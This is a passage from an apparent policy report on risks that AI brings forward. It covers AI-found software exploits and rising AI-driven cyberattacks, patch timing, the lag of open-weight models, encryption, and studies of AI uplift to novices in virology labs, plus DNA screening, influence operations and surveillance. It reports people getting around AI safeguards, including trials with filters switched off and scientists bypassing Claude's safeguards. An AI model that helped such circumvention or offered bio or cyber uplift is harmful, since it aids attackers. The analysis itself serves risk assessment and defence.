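Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits with the same surrounding software. The new model, GPT-6 Cyber, produced 5.7 times as many. Part of this increase may come from specialised training, because GPT-6 Cyber is a security version and GPT-5.6 Sol is not. On a separate test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent and the previous security version 32.1 per cent. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer,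 Mozilla, classed as high severity.

AI is finding software flaws that human experts had missed for decades, as well as finding new ones sooner. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview often found flaws that were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

### Attacks since September

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Attackers had combined AI tools that security professionals built for authorised tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports that one of these tools was allegedly used in an attack on the European Commission. Some attacks caused downtime, while others gave intruders access they could use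 later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

Reported breaches have also risen in Japan. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was more than seven times higher in October than in the spring. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but a victim often can't tell what tools an intruder used. A single flaw in a popular product can also produce hundreds of reports, so two weeks of data can't show how much AI contributed.

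On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). A month earlier, NCSC's *Cyber chief* had forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. The FBI warned of attempts, which are weaker evidence of harm than breaches.

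These reports come from three countries and agree on the timing, so a real rise is likely, but none of them compares the autumn with what would have happened without AI. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that officials said at the start of November that they had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's later statement is compatible with this, because the attacks it described exploited weaknesses that were already known.

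The NCSC stresses that the attacks are not new. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency said that AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. In its annual review (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), the NCSC also expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not the attackers' goals.

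The NCSC's view is credible because it deals with the incidents directly. But the attackers it describes mostly used cheap models against neglected systems. Zero Energy had better defences than the institute's earlier networks, and the strongest models still got through. Good practice may therefore stop a smaller share of attacks once criminals have such models.

### Discovery, patch, installation

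The offence-defence balance describes whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. With software flaws, it depends largely on timing. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch and install it on every affected machine, while attackers have to find the flaw and build an exploit. A machine is exposed from the moment attackers have an exploit until its owner installs the patch.

AI speeds up the discovery and patching of software flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than 1,000 flaws in October, and that large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update. People are still a constraint on this work. Checking the 1,724 Linux findings at an hour each would take one person about a working year.

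Installing patches depends much less on AI than writing them does. A phone can update itself overnight, but a hospital may need to test an update with its scanners and then find a time to restart them. A factory may stop its machines for maintenance only once a year. Some equipment is so old that the manufacturer no longer issues patches. The NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

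A patch can also help attackers, because the change shows them where the flaw was. If they take E days to build an exploit after the patch comes out, and an organisation takes I days to install the patch, the organisation is exposed for I − E days. The numbers in this table are invented.

| How the organisation updates | Days to install | Days exposed if an exploit takes 20 days | Days exposed if an exploit takes 1 day |
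|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly | 30 | 10 | 29 |
| At a yearly shutdown | 365 | 345 | 364 |
| Never, because no patch exists for its equipment | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Faster exploits nearly triple the exposure of an office that updates its software monthly, but barely change that of a factory that updates once a year, because the factory was already exposed for most of the year. The factory's risk still grows, because criminals can attack organisations that weren't worth the effort before if an attack costs $50 instead of weeks of an expert's time.

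Writing patches faster doesn't change any number in the table, because the count starts when the patch comes out. It helps when attackers find the flaw first. If defenders then discover the flaw and release a patch in two days instead of 90, every machine is exposed for 88 fewer days.

The NCSC now advises organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Keeping old equipment off the internet also protects it, because attackers online can't reach it directly. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", so the advice applies beyond banks and power companies.

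AI could also speed up part of the installation stage. It could find forgotten machines, test an update on a simulated copy of a network or rewrite a program that nobody maintains. Managers would still have to approve the downtime and pay for new equipment. The earlier timeline for different fields included no physical time for software security. That is right for finding flaws, but fixing them everywhere does take physical time. Faster AI research would therefore speed up new attacks more than it would speed up full protection.

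### Can defenders win in the long run?

Defenders have several lasting advantages. A company has the full source code of its own product and can search it before release, while attackers often see only the finished program. Flaws removed at that stage never need a patch. One fix protects everybody who installs it, so defenders can share the cost. OpenAI's search cost $1.2 million, far less than the value of the computers that run Linux. Because a program contains a limited number of flaws, repeated searches should eventually find fewer.

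However, this may take a while. If the Linux maintainers had used GPT-5.6 Sol and fixed all 166 flaws it could exploit, GPT-6 Cyber could still have exploited at least 782 others. A new model may find many flaws in code where the previous one found none, so defenders have to repeat the search with each new model, ideally before attackers get it. Programmers also keep adding new code, and with AI they can add it much faster.

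The transition could be dangerous because flaws that accumulated over decades are coming to light within months, and organisations can't replace decades of equipment that quickly. Attackers also need only one opening, and a company that patches 99 per cent of its 2,000 machines in time still leaves 20 exposed.

The argument that defenders will benefit is strong for well-funded software that updates itself, such as browsers and phones. It is much weaker for hospitals, small firms and factories, where the transition could last as long as the equipment does. The attacks of late 2026 support this distinction. They exploited known weaknesses, so quicker discovery by defenders would have done little to help the victims.

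Repeated searches of the same program would show whether defenders are getting ahead. If each new, better model finds fewer serious flaws in the Linux kernel than the last, the kernel is running out of them. A steady or rising number would mean that maintainers are removing flaws no faster than new code adds them and better models uncover them.

### Six months until anyone can download it

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor how people use it, block criminals or take it back, and users can train away its refusals. Defenders therefore have a limited period, before open models match the strongest closed ones, in which most attackers have weaker tools.

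Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months. The AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. One open model the institute tested was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at narrow tasks, but only as good as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in simulated networks. So open models seem to be further behind in carrying out long attacks than in the individual skills those attacks require.

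If Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models holds, an open model could match the September 2026 abilities of GPT-6 Astra by March or April 2027. With a four-month gap, it could do so in January 2027. Anyone could then use a model without safeguards to run attacks like the one on Zero Energy. These dates are extrapolated from past gaps, and the next gap could be longer or shorter.

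Defenders can use the delay to search important software with the strongest models, publish patches and get them installed. To help them, OpenAI initially gave only approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a tool for finding and fixing flaws. Six months is plenty of time to patch a browser that updates itself. An organisation that updates only during a yearly shutdown has about an even chance of reaching the next one in that time. Equipment without patches benefits from the delay only if its owner disconnects or replaces it.

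Illegal resale also shortens the delay, because it already gives some attackers access to closed models. And the delay does not protect anyone from today's open models, which were evidently capable enough for many of the attacks the NCSC saw.

### What the new mathematics means for encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The widely used cipher AES does this with a secret key that both sides share. Other systems, such as RSA, let two strangers communicate safely without sharing a secret first. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers.

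OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new 3-SAT algorithm is unlikely to threaten either, because turning the task of breaking a cipher into a 3-SAT problem adds too many variables for the algorithm to help.

Mathematicians have long known ways to factor numbers in less than exponential time, and engineers chose RSA's 2,048-bit key length with this in mind. The best known method for ordinary computers would take very roughly 2^112 steps to break such a key, far more than anyone can carry out. Using the new algorithm through a simple translation into 3-SAT would take far longer. The translation has to describe the multiplication of two 1,024-bit numbers, which takes more than a million variables. Even if the algorithm needed only 2^√n steps for n variables, which the refutation does not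 guarantee, it would take more than 2^1000 steps.

AES has keys of a fixed length, such as 128 bits, so an attacker can always try all 2^128 of them. The hypothesis concerned how fast the work grows as problems get larger, and we can infer little from that about one problem of fixed size. Suppose the 3-SAT version of AES has 10,000 variables and the algorithm takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps. That grows more slowly than any exponential, but here it comes to about 2^750 steps, so trying every key would be much quicker.

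The hypothesis about 3-SAT never guaranteed that these ciphers were safe, because it was about the hardest 3-SAT problems, while a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't give us a faster way to factor numbers.

The AI results weaken one reason for trusting ciphers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard or that AES is secure. People believe both largely because experts have tried for decades to find a fast way to factor or to break AES, and failed. AI has now solved several problems on which experts had failed for just as long, so their failure is weaker evidence. If serious attempts by AI also failed, that would restore some of the confidence.

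Flaws in ordinary software are a more immediate threat to private data than mathematical advances that could break encryption. An attacker who takes full control of a computer, as OpenAI's system did 948 times in its tests, can read messages before the computer encrypts them or after it decrypts them.

If somebody found a practical way to break a common cipher, the delay in installing fixes would matter more than for any other flaw. Every website, bank card and device that used the cipher would have to switch to a new one, which could take years. Anyone who had copied encrypted messages before the switch could still read them afterwards.

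## If biology speeds up later, does the biological weapons risk come later too?

Biological weapons could become easier to make years before AI labour has much effect on the medicines patients can get. Most of the wait for a new drug is for clinical trials and proof of safety, and somebody who wants to cause harm skips both. Their work is mainly in the laboratory, so the danger could come closer to when AI speeds up the laboratory sciences than to when it speeds up medicine.

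A field's speed-up is how much faster it produces new results, but an attacker may only want to repeat old ones. An AI system could raise the risk without discovering anything, by explaining existing knowledge well and correcting a beginner's mistakes. Biology's average rate of progress is therefore a poor guide to when the danger will arrive.

But an attacker who skips the trials still needs a laboratory. The table shows how the constraints from the start of the report apply to both kinds of work.

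| Constraint | Somebody developing a medicine | Somebody seeking harm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical experiments | Has to make, grow and test material | Also has to make and grow material |
| Data | Needs results from many patients | Needs little new data to repeat known work, but a great deal to design something new |
| Regulation | Needs permission at almost every stage | Ignores permission, but has to hide from the police and from suppliers' checks |
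| Tacit skill | Can hire specialists and ask colleagues | Has to find or learn the skill in secret |
| Verification | Has to prove safety and benefit in people | Needs no proof of safety, but may not know whether the work has succeeded |

Secrecy makes some of these constraints tighter for attackers than for drug companies. A covert group whose experiment keeps failing would struggle to get help the way a company can, by calling the supplier, hiring a consultant or describing the problem at a conference. The timing of the risk therefore depends largely on how hard the practical skills are to learn and how much AI helps people learn them.

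### Tacit skill in past weapons programmes

The main historical evidence comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book based on archival research and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It covers the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She found that the work was slow, difficult and expensive, and that it rarely achieved what its sponsors expected, however much they spent.

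Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them. Written procedures are therefore seldom enough, and scientists learn the rest from each other. In an earlier article with the same main title, she argued that these intangible obstacles held back small state and terrorist programmes as well as large ones. They matter especially in covert programmes, because secrecy restricts who may share knowledge with whom.

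In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of the book, Adalja (2015) describes how it changed his thinking. Audiences almost always asked him why nobody had carried out a large biological attack if the process was so easy, and he had never found his answers satisfactory. A better answer is at least partly that the work is difficult, and perhaps also that few people want to carry out such an attack.

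Five programmes are a small sample, though, and all of them predate today's AI. A programme can also be dangerous even if it disappoints its sponsors. The history is strong evidence that money and published papers were not enough in the past, but weaker evidence about what someone with new tools could do.

Companies now sell made-to-order DNA, prepared materials and routine laboratory services, so scientists have less to do by hand. Videos show techniques that students would once have learned in person. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that communications technology has already eroded part of the tacit knowledge barrier. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), where she works, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed that technology removes the barrier, arguing that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Ginkgo's self-driving laboratory fits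 her view because it still needed experienced operators. But an AI system, unlike older laboratory equipment, can also teach people how to use a tool.

Scientists at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, object that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Their paper, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026), ranks these skills by how long they take to learn. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Working out the cause of an undocumented failure takes years of experience.

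The essay also points out how many people have the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that basic laboratory work can be learned, but not that basic skills would be enough to make a weapon. The second claim is more important to the essay, and it could hardly be demonstrated in public.

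The disagreement is partly about what the attacker wants. States wanted weapons that worked reliably on a large scale, which takes the expert judgement that both sides agree is hard to acquire. A small group might settle for much less, so evidence from past state programmes is a better guide to large, sophisticated weapons than to cruder attempts.

### What tests of knowledge show

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures whether an AI system can answer the kind of practical questions that come up in a virology laboratory. It does not directly measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with AI than with other available help. Virologists wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions, 172 of which include images. A person or AI system gets credit for a question only by identifying every correct statement in a list.

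*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading AI model in 2025 did better than 94 per cent of the expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, places Beam, a newer model, among the best performers on the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1 per cent. The report cautions that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a harmful project from start to finish.

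Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested what ordinary people could do with such models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Ten had backgrounds outside science and answered written questions, with AI on some and without it on others. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and the researchers assigned each of them to work either with or without AI. Everyone could use the internet. The AI group used models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

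With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while experts with the internet but no AI scored 22.2 per cent. The comparison with experts is not quite fair, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time.

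The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have. On a long virology task where the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, those with AI scored no better than those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helps mainly with finding the right information, though an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that task.

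Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. But some may have run into refusals without mentioning them, and companies have changed their safeguards since.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In an early pilot study, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, a common exercise in biology (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, a model from 2024. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

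So few people took part that chance could easily explain this difference, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. The researchers' observations are more informative than the numbers. An earlier version of ChatGPT with video and audio often told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. People also found o1's answers so long that reading them slowed their work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that followed in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off. Both groups attempted five tasks that together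 resembled the work of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in, and nobody taught them how. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in a properly equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI therefore showed no benefit on this measure.

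Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

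The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. They calculated that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

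The AI Security Institute has been more worried by its own results. Its December 2025 report found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Writing a feasible plan is closer to a knowledge test than to the Active Site trial, so the planning result doesn't contradict the trial's weak result.

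### Why strong scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

A practical project fails if any essential step fails, while a test gives credit for each question separately. Suppose a novice has a 30 per cent chance of making a workable plan and must then complete three practical steps, each with a 40 per cent chance of success. The chance of finishing is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2 per cent. If AI triples the chance of a workable plan to 90 per cent but doesn't help with the practical steps, the chance of finishing rises to about 6 per cent. In a trial with 75 people in each group, one or two would be expected to succeed without AI and about four with it. A trial of this size would usually be too small to detect that difference, even though AI had tripled the success rate.

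Novices also have to know what to ask. Experts write test questions in precise technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details matter or be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

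The models also made mistakes, and a newer analysis suggests that these mattered more than the first one showed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written with Jon Sanders for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, uses the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to re-examine a task in which people had to choose materials on a computer before using them at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the other 44 seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill.

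But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Measured against those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41 per cent instead of 21 per cent. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The real number would probably be lower, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

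Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore show more uplift. However, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill was also an obstacle, and better advice would remove only part of the difficulty.

Much of the more worrying evidence comes from SecureBio, which built the virology test, took part in the study with Scale AI and helped to reanalyse the Active Site trial. The trial received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, though its researchers registered their main measure in advance and judged the results without knowing who had used AI. SecureBio and the AI companies have different interests in the outcome. A new trial with current models would do more to settle the question than further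 argument about the old trial.

### Three risks with different timing

Whether the danger comes early depends on who is doing the work and how new it is.

| Risk | What AI would have to provide | What would still hold people back |
|---|---|---|
| Novices repeat known work | Correct advice and help with mistakes | Practical skill and access to materials |
| Skilled groups work faster | Reading, planning and analysis | Laboratory capacity and secrecy |
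| Somebody designs a new agent with biological AI models | Reliable predictions of how it would behave | Missing data and the need for experiments |

The risk from novices can grow without any progress in biology, because the knowledge already exists. It depends on how well AI can teach and correct people. The largest trial's estimate that uplift was probably below 2.6-fold applies only to the models tested, which are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case, partly because people will get better at using AI and may combine it with other tools. But their trial gave participants a finished laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial may therefore understate how much newer models can help and overstate how often a novice working alone would succeed.

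Skilled groups could benefit sooner than novices, because they already have the skills that AI is worst at teaching. AI would help them much as it helps other biologists, by doing some of the desk work but not the experiments. In Anthropic's economic model, the gain from current AI is 1.4 times for chemistry, which has a similar share of physical work to biology. A covert group might gain less, since it can't easily hire more people to do experiments. There are far fewer skilled people than potential novices, but each is much more likely to succeed.

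There is little public evidence on skilled users. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of concern in which scientists had used Claude for biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the users got around some of the company's safeguards, but that Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm. The cases show that capable researchers want this kind of help, but not that anyone was building a weapon.

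They also show why this risk is hard to measure. A legitimate virologist and a malicious one may ask many of the same questions, and a trial can't recruit people who admit to malicious intent. Researchers could get at least a rough estimate by measuring how much AI speeds up ordinary experts at harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

New biological agents designed with AI would probably come later, because biological AI models lack the data they would need. These models, such as AlphaFold, learn from experimental data and predict or design biological molecules. A summary post on the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reports that the models had a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease.

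A model that can design a single protein can't necessarily predict the behaviour of a whole organism, and a dangerous property usually depends on many parts of an organism and on how the host's body responds. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026) explains that the National Academies therefore assessed design ability separately at different levels of biological complexity. Since that assessment, general-purpose models have become able to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, but this is weak evidence about their ability to design more complex biological systems.

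Because good datasets are still scarce in most of biology, new ones could give early warning of this risk. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), the National Academies regard biological data as the leading indicator of what models will be able to do. If researchers assembled a large, clean dataset on some dangerous property, models that could predict it might follow. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, accordingly treats governing biological data as a separate task from governing biological AI tools and general-purpose models.

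The Congressional Research Service pointed out in November 2026 that AI-generated designs may not work, and that somebody has to make and test them to find out. Designers of new biological agents therefore face the same slow experiments as other biologists, and laboratory robots would remove only some of the delay.

American policy makes the same distinction. A White House policy from July 2026 restricts research that would create or modify certain dangerous agents, including research that starts from a computer design. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not prohibit purely computational work, such as developing the design software, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved.

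Different parts of the biological weapons risk could therefore arrive at different times. The help that AI gives to novices and skilled groups could grow while most of biology still moves slowly, but AI-designed agents depend much more on the field's progress in collecting data. Vaccines and treatments have to wait for faster clinical trials and none of these three risks does, so a gap between danger and protection could open even if biology as a whole speeds up late.

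### Who checks orders for DNA

AI advice doesn't provide the physical material, so a check on the sale of synthetic DNA can work however capable the AI is. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy. If an order raises concern, the supplier can question the customer, refuse the order or report it.

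Screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2002 researchers made a virus from chemically produced DNA, and companies started to consider how to prevent misuse. They had screening software by the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In April 2024 the US government made screening a condition of its research funding. Grant holders were to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the government's screening framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order in May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace the framework.

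The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research has to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to use screening software that a government standards agency has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

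The policy is stricter than its predecessor, mainly because the government will test suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. But it still applies only to people who take federal research money, so it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers that serve both groups may choose to screen all their customers, but the policy doesn't require it. Those that screen also bear a cost that competitors can avoid. A later administration could withdraw the policy, and the standards agency's work depends on funding.

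Closing this gap would take a law. The United States has no general law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from one programme for listed agents and toxins. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed it too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Industries rarely ask for regulation of their own products, but a rule that covers every supplier would also protect careful suppliers from being undercut. Members of both parties have introduced bills in the House and the Senate, and NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term.

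DNA is easy to ship, so other countries' rules matter too. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, notes that the European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States would have to follow them. This would work best for companies that depend on American customers.

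Screening systems that look for known dangers may also have trouble with new designs made by AI. In a 2025 study in *Science*, researchers found a gap of this kind in screening software and repaired it. Google DeepMind has developed a watermark for AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept that marks a design without spoiling its function. A watermark could help a supplier establish where a sequence came from, but only if the developers of design tools adopt it.

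The new American policy takes full effect in October 2027. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In about a year, AI models corrected several of the mistakes that had held novices back, so their advice could improve a good deal more before screening reaches those targets.

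## Which other dangerous technologies would come early, and which late?

Abundant AI labour would bring some dangers forward much more than others, and those that need the least physical work should come first. A propaganda campaign needs little more than computers and an internet connection, while a nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium and the factories to make it. The four constraints on science apply here too, although people who break the law can ignore regulation, as with biological weapons.

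### Persuasion

AI can write and translate an influence campaign's articles and script its fake recordings, and organisers can distribute everything online within minutes. None of this needs a laboratory or a permit. Organisers can count clicks and shares the same day, but finding out whether anybody changed their mind is much harder.

But writing was never the hardest part of an influence campaign. In 2024 OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said AI helped campaigns produce more and translate better, but not reach people in a credible way, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. OpenAI rates the impact of campaigns from 1 to 6, based on how far their stories spread. Few have risen above 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

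Two campaigns that OpenAI described on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, reached further. One came from Russia and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the campaign ran a research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI rated it 5, its highest rating so far. During protests in Bolivia, for example, the group released a fake recording about the water supply in La Paz, and the government had to deny the story.

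AI contributed less to this campaign than the rating might suggest. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and AI forgeries were a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In the case that reached furthest, the operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report about one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. A person could have written the email to the schools in a few minutes without AI. OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for some events they had nothing to do with.

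The second campaign, from Iran, used AI for both articles and social media comments. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments only 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT could help write both, but the articles appeared in outlets that already had readers. Even so, few readers reacted to them. AI did lower the language barrier. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian campaign would have struggled to write such convincing English a few years ago.

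OpenAI has seen the same pattern across the 30 campaigns it has exposed in two and a half years. Campaigns that got into real media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. This evidence covers only campaigns that OpenAI caught on its own service, and more careful operators may use open-weight models that no company monitors. The evidence suggests that AI has so far reduced the effort that persuasion takes without making it much more effective, because it is still hard to reach an audience that trusts the source. AI agents might make this easier by spending months building reputations for thousands of invented journalists, although editors would probably become more suspicious.

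### Surveillance

Many governments already have the data they would need to watch their citizens, such as phone records, camera footage and online posts, but they have lacked enough people to go through it. Suppose a million people each send 50 messages a day. If reading one takes ten seconds, a government would need about 17,000 full-time readers to read them all. If an AI model could read each message for a hundredth of a cent, the same work would cost $5,000 a day.

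Mistakes limit the use of AI to identify suspects less than they limit its use in science, because a government that doesn't mind questioning innocent people has little reason to check carefully whom the model flags. In countries with strong courts, the law may be the main constraint.

Public evidence shows attempts at misuse but not how well they worked. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts, apparently from China, that used or tried to use American models in connection with what looked like a surveillance operation. A year later, OpenAI linked other accounts to Chinese law enforcement. These users planned influence campaigns, reported dissidents' accounts in bulk and drafted forged documents, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. The model refused some requests, but related work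 continued with other tools, so one company's refusals give only limited protection.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in a paper for Forethought that the effect on politics could be large. Even a dictator needs officials and police officers, who can abandon him. If AI did their work and followed his orders, he would depend on far fewer people. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that better surveillance could also help stop somebody preparing a biological attack.

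### Autonomous weapons

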